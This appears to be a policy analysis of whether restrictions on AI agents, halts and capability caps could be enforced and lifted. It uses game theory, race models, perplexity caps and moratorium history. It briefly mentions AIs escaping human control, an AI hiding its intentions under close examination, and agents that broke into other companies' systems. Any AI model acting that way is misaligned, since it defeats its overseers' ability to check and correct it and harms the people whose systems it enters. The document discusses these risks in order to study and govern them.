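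They also think it may eventually be possible to protect all critical computer systems, but that AI that can attack them will probably exist first. This period of vulnerability seems to have begun. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs that fill most software, while the verified libraries are a small part of the code in use.

The value of partial protection depends on what an attack requires. If an attacker needs only one of several weaknesses, defenders have to close nearly all of them. Suppose an agent can try ten independent routes into a power grid and each has a 90% chance of being secure. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Making each route 99% secure lowers it to about 10%.

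Even weak defences can help a lot if an attacker has to complete several stages. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, verified controls could stop the attack at the design software, the AI chips, the DNA synthesiser or the drones. If each of these four controls had an independent 50% chance of stopping the attack, it would succeed only about 6% of the time.

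This partly answers the biological objection by moving the defence to the stages before release. It works best against known pathogens, which a synthesiser can check for against a fixed list. A specification that covers new pathogens would require a model of how molecules cause disease. The stages also may not be independent, because an attacker with an older synthesiser and a stolen model could avoid two of the four controls at once.

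A halt could give defenders more time to replace vulnerable software with verified software. They could keep using existing AI, which can write proofs, while training limits stopped attackers from getting much stronger models. Verified security would also help enforce the halt by making it harder to steal model weights or interfere with monitoring equipment. ARIA is considering a verified firewall for the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which would be useful with or without a halt.

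Partial protection also lowers what an unrestricted agent can gain for its owner. Suppose a criminal group would make $100 million if its agent escaped detection and lose $100 million if it were caught. Breaking the rules would be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were below 50%. If better security cut the possible gain to $10 million, the chance would have to be below about 9%. Enforcement could then be much less thorough and still deter the group.

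That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't care about money or punishment, or to an AI that has escaped human control. Better security would still limit what either could do. But it would have little effect on a company that wanted an unlicensed agent to write software or run its accounts, because its profit wouldn't depend on breaking into anything.

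## Would restrictions on agents have to be permanent?

Governments would probably need lasting rules for agents, but not necessarily a lasting ban. "Permanent restrictions" could mean a ban on agents, a rule that agents need a safety guarantee, or a cap on how capable any AI may become.

A permanent ban on agents would leave people with only tools. Safety concerns would justify that only if nobody could ever make agents safe. Once someone could make safe agents, the ban would keep them off the market along with dangerous ones. Voters might still want the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping people in charge of important decisions.

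A rule requiring safety guarantees resembles ordinary licensing. Regulators have certified airliners for decades without banning flying, and nobody expects them to stop. Unrestricted agents would stay illegal, as uncertified airliners are, but anyone who could supply the guarantee could sell an agent.

A cap on computation would apply to both tools and agents, with or without safety guarantees. Aguirre proposes starting with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it (roughly 100,000 H100s), and adjusting both later. MIRI's draft would ban training runs as small as 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Whichever training limit governments chose, they would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved to hold capability constant.

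### Why restrictions might have to last

The main argument for lasting restrictions is that if anyone may build unrestricted agents, and those agents do more work for the money, many customers will switch to them. Makers of safe systems then earn less and have less to spend on catching up. A government that wants safe systems to keep their market share therefore has to maintain the restrictions for as long as unrestricted agents do more for the money. It could be strongly tempted to lift them, since agents added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth in RAND's simulations.

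This argument is weakest in aviation, medicine and other markets where regulators already demand evidence of safety. It also assumes that unrestricted agents remain dangerous. If researchers found a way to make ordinary agents safe, makers of guaranteed-safe systems might still lose customers, but nobody would have a safety reason to prevent that. A restriction can therefore end when unrestricted agents either lose their competitive advantage or stop being dangerous.

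Unrestricted agents may always keep some advantage, because checking a system for safety always takes time and money. Airlines could likewise save money in any year by skipping inspections, which is why inspection rules have no end date. This is a much stronger argument for permanently requiring safety guarantees than for permanently banning agents.

### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows when rivals would hold back without being forced to. Two rivals, which could be companies or countries, both use safe systems. Either can switch to unrestricted agents and gain g. Each switch also adds a probability p of a disaster that costs both rivals L. A rival that considers only its own interests switches if

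g > p × L

With g = 10 and p = 5%, the break-even value of L is 200. If L is 100, a rival's expected loss is 5, so it switches. If L is 1,000, the expected loss is 50, and the rival does not switch.

Somewhat below that value, both rivals switch and both regret it. These are the expected results when L is 150, treating the two risks as independent:

| | B keeps safe systems | B switches |
|---|---|---|
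| A keeps safe systems | 0 for both | A loses 7.5, B gains 2.5 |
| A switches | A gains 2.5, B loses 7.5 | Both lose 4.6 |

A and B each do better by switching, whatever the other does. But when both switch, each ends up 4.6 worse off than if neither had, so an enforced restriction would help both.

If both rivals believed p was 5%, they wouldn't need an agreement at L = 1,000. But a rival who believed p was 0.5% would expect to lose only 5 and would switch. The more cautious rival would then face what it considers an expected loss of 50. Such disagreements could last a long time, since nobody can measure p by waiting for disasters.

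More rivals make this worse, because the most optimistic one can act alone. If 20 companies each had an independent 10% chance of estimating p to be below the break-even value of 1%, there would be an 88% chance that at least one switched. So an enforced rule may be necessary even when most developers recognise the danger.

The same game suggests that a rule requiring agents to be guaranteed safe would be easier to maintain than a ban on agents. At L = 100, a rival allowed to use only tools would switch to unrestricted agents. If it could legally use guaranteed-safe agents that delivered 8 of the 10 points of gain at negligible risk, it would gain only 2 more points by breaking the rule and face an expected loss of 5. The rule would need little enforcement against a rival that believed those figures.

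The temptation to switch also changes as the technology improves. With L at 100 and p at 5%, suppose safe systems catch up and g shrinks by 20% a year. Then g falls below the expected loss in a little over three years. If safety research also lowers p by 10% a year, this takes almost six years, because the expected loss is shrinking too. Making unrestricted agents safer can therefore prolong the temptation to build them, though it also lowers the expected loss from building them.

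### When safety slows a team down

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models an AI race in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If a team wins, s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

The model includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely. At e = 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the assumptions imply that each chooses

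s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which their skill can vary. A larger μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

With two teams, μ = 1 and complete enmity, safety (s) is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster in the model is zero. Rivals who shared the benefits of AI, and so minded losing less, might need weaker restrictions. A single international project would remove the race, which is one advantage of the monitored project that MIRI wants.

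Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind, for example, can see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. This doesn't happen in the two-rival game, because the gain from switching doesn't depend on who is ahead. Both models leave out enforcement, so they show what rivals would be tempted to do without it.

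### Closed gates that could reopen

Aguirre would close what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence without setting a date for reopening them. The closure is meant to give people time and control. After that, they might build some form of controllable AGI, if that proves possible. They might even let machines run the world, if convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us* (Aguirre, 2025), he calls for strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global discussion before anyone goes further.

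He argues for waiting until AGI is safe because almost everyone could still enjoy its benefits later, whereas a catastrophe might be irreversible. People who died during the wait would miss those benefits. He expects existing AI to supply plenty of growth in the meantime, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of the GPT-4 generation could drive 20 or 30 years of growth.

In practice, Aguirre's scheme is closer to a requirement for guarantees than to a permanent ban, since even full AGI could get a licence if its guarantees were strong enough. The computation caps would remain as a backstop, and governments would have to raise them if a proposed system needed more computation.

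MIRI would keep its restrictions until its conditions for lifting them are met, which could take decades or, according to Barnett and Scher's earlier paper, centuries. Restrictions that long would be effectively permanent for anyone alive today. They could also continue after the conditions are met, because the US and China must both agree to any amendment. Either country could block the end of the halt, perhaps because it was behind in AI and benefited from the freeze.

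### From guardrail to safe agent

Bengio and colleagues expect some developers to keep building agents despite the risks. They plan to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for those agents, and later to study whether and how anyone could build a superintelligent agent safely. Researchers might describe several designs and ask Scientist AI how likely each was to cause a particular harm, and why. They could test its explanations in small experiments, discard the worst designs and try again.

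If this worked, a ban on agents could end, but some rules would have to remain. A guardrail might allow only actions with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, but if the world's agents took a billion such actions a day, they could still cause up to 1,000 serious harms daily. Regulators would have to limit the total risk and make sure no company removed its guardrail.

The plan also requires Scientist AI to predict the behaviour of agents that may be more capable than it is. LawZero might need an exemption from a strict halt to train a powerful version. No test of Scientist AI has been published so far, so this way to end a ban is still a research plan.

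Guaranteed-safe agents could replace a ban without a stage in which people use only tools. A regulator could lift the ban gradually, approving these agents one market at a time as engineers produced specifications and world models that the regulator trusted. Agents for data-centre scheduling might qualify early, and agents that give medical advice much later.

This would leave the ban in place longest for general office work and research, where specifications are hardest to write and unrestricted agents have the greatest advantage. Governments would therefore face the most pressure to lift the ban for this work, even though they would have the least assurance that doing so was safe.

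### Limits that rise with safeguards

AI companies have begun to discuss a cap on model intelligence that would change over time. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, October 2026) describes an emerging push to limit how smart language models may become. Newton heard the idea debated at a conference in Berkeley, where recent incidents had added to the urgency.

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people became more capable.

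This proposal might always include a limit, but its level would not be permanent, and developers could keep building agents below it. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards, but too harsh if an outside body could refuse permission.

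The suggested yardstick comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers also express this as pretraining loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 2.1 here. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

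A perplexity limit would avoid one weakness of a compute threshold because it applies to the resulting model, however efficiently the developer trained it. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, someone at METR makes the similar point that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains. Developers can also watch the loss during training and stop before they cross a limit, whereas they usually test for dangerous abilities later.

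Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it covers only the first stage of training and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

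DeepSeek's R1, for example, far outperformed its base model at mathematics after reinforcement learning, but a limit on the base model's perplexity would have applied equally to both.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how large this gap is. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading laboratories, ten years under a fixed perplexity cap would produce roughly as much progress as five years without one. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a cap left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would then put more effort into both, so progress could be faster than he estimated.

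Publishing perplexity might also intensify competition. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information makes a race more dangerous. But rivals can't enforce a shared limit without some way to compare their models. If the limit is binding, a company that learns a rival is slightly ahead has less opportunity to overtake it by cutting corners.

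Anthropic has adopted some smaller delays on its own. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and postponed initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A few weeks may be enough to fix a known security problem, but not to meet conditions like MIRI's. Companies may also struggle to agree on anything stronger. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every frontier developer to do it together.

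A moving cap on perplexity would do little by itself to help tools compete with agents, because a tool and an agent built on the same model have the same perplexity. The required safeguards could help guaranteed-safe AI more. If every developer had to pay for safety evidence before each advance, the makers of guaranteed-safe systems would no longer be the only ones paying for it.

### Could tools stay dominant by choice?

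The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has explored a future in which tools remain the main form of advanced AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its Tool AI scenario after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. They present it as plausible under specific conditions but do not claim it is the most likely or most desirable future.

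The scenario assumes that society concentrates on scaling up systems that assist people and have limited agency, and that those systems can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In a Foresight podcast episode, Aguirre discussed the incentives and liability rules that such a future might need.

Those two conditions wouldn't be enough in a competitive market. If tools delivered 90% of what agents could, a rival might still switch to agents for the remaining 10%. Without a ban, tools would stay dominant only if the extra gain were small, if buyers valued human control for its own sake, or if liability made unrestricted agents too expensive. The first two of these might be true in medicine or education, where people often want a professional to make the decision. They are much less likely to be true in software development or trading.

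A scenario can help people imagine such a world and identify what it would require, but it isn't evidence that tools would win. Foresight worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones in the scenario. Those questions could eventually provide some evidence.

### How a temporary halt could become indefinite

In the 2023 debate about a pause, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, repeatedly extend a temporary one, or set requirements so strict that nobody could meet them. The history of moratoriums is mixed:

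| Moratorium | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Research resumed under safety guidelines within two years |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced special reviews |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Tests resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned them indefinitely |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A planned three-month moratorium led to a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |

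The two research moratoriums are encouraging because governments replaced them with rules for doing the work more safely. But Germany's experience supports Barnett's concern. Its moratorium affected a valuable industry, so commercial demand alone doesn't guarantee a government will lift a halt.

Barnett's third route is a particular danger for a rule that requires guarantees. Building new nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, which Barnett attributes partly to regulation. A law requiring a mathematical guarantee against all serious harm would similarly ban general agents in practice, since no developer can provide such a guarantee. A regulator could avoid this by demanding evidence in proportion to the risk, as Aguirre proposes, and accepting a stated probability of failure where proof is impossible.

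Barnett doubts that any standard of proof would be met soon. Developers fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, and he thinks it might take decades or centuries to rule that out. Supporters of a halt can reply that if nobody can produce good evidence of safety after decades of work, the halt should continue. That reply is convincing only while the halt is still reducing the risk. Each year of delay has a large economic cost, and if safety research had stalled, another year would bring little benefit.

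Nora Belrose argued that a halt could stall research on controlling AI. Researchers learn how to control AI by trying methods on real models, observing the failures and correcting them. A halt would confine them to existing models, so they might never collect the evidence about stronger systems needed to end the halt. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when safety researchers had no general AI to study and, in Belrose's view, achieved little.

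The comparison is weaker now. Belrose's example in 2023 was GPT-4, and researchers in a halt that began today would have far more capable models. Those models have also shown problems worth studying, including agents that broke into other companies' systems. But evidence from them might not apply to superintelligence. MIRI's monitored project could provide better evidence by building slightly stronger models under supervision, so it would be essential to ending the halt.

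### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

Belrose also argued that governments probably couldn't establish a global pause, and that it would do more harm than good if they did. In Belrose's view, countries would have enormous economic and military incentives to refuse or cheat, so enforcing a pause might require a world authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. Belrose considers such a tyranny an existential risk in itself.

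Barnett made a similar case by comparing AI to tax havens. Governments would collectively benefit from minimum taxes on capital, but individual countries still profit by undercutting them. Since advanced AI could be worth far more to a country than becoming a tax haven, he expected even more cheating. He thought sustaining a halt for more than a few decades could plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain about this.

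The comparison works only for countries that consider the danger small. A tax haven doesn't risk destroying itself, so it resembles a rival whose L is close to zero in the two-rival game. A government that expected a rogue AI to kill its own citizens would have much less reason to cheat and much more reason to help catch cheaters, but governments that disagree about p remain a problem.

Aguirre thinks the first limits would need surprisingly little surveillance. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin with them and with large data centres. Chips could report how much computation they performed, without revealing data or models, and anyone could inspect the reporting software. Each government could enforce the agreed rules at home, as governments do under many treaties.

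Aguirre would also let several authorities share control of the chips. If a chip needed permission from any three of five governments, for example, no single government could exempt itself or shut down everyone else's AI. This would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it, since three governments could still collude. Leaving chips without such controls also risks tyranny, because a company or state that controlled superintelligence might be even harder to restrain.

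These answers are good for a short halt but much weaker for a long one, when dangerous training runs may need only ordinary computers. Barnett calculated that even if a ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, ordinary progress might undo the increase within a decade. He thought it might eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that cost only about $1 million in 2023.

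Governments would then have to choose between restricting research and inspecting ordinary computers. They would face this choice even if they permanently required licenses for agents, because an unlicensed developer could train a dangerous agent on those computers.
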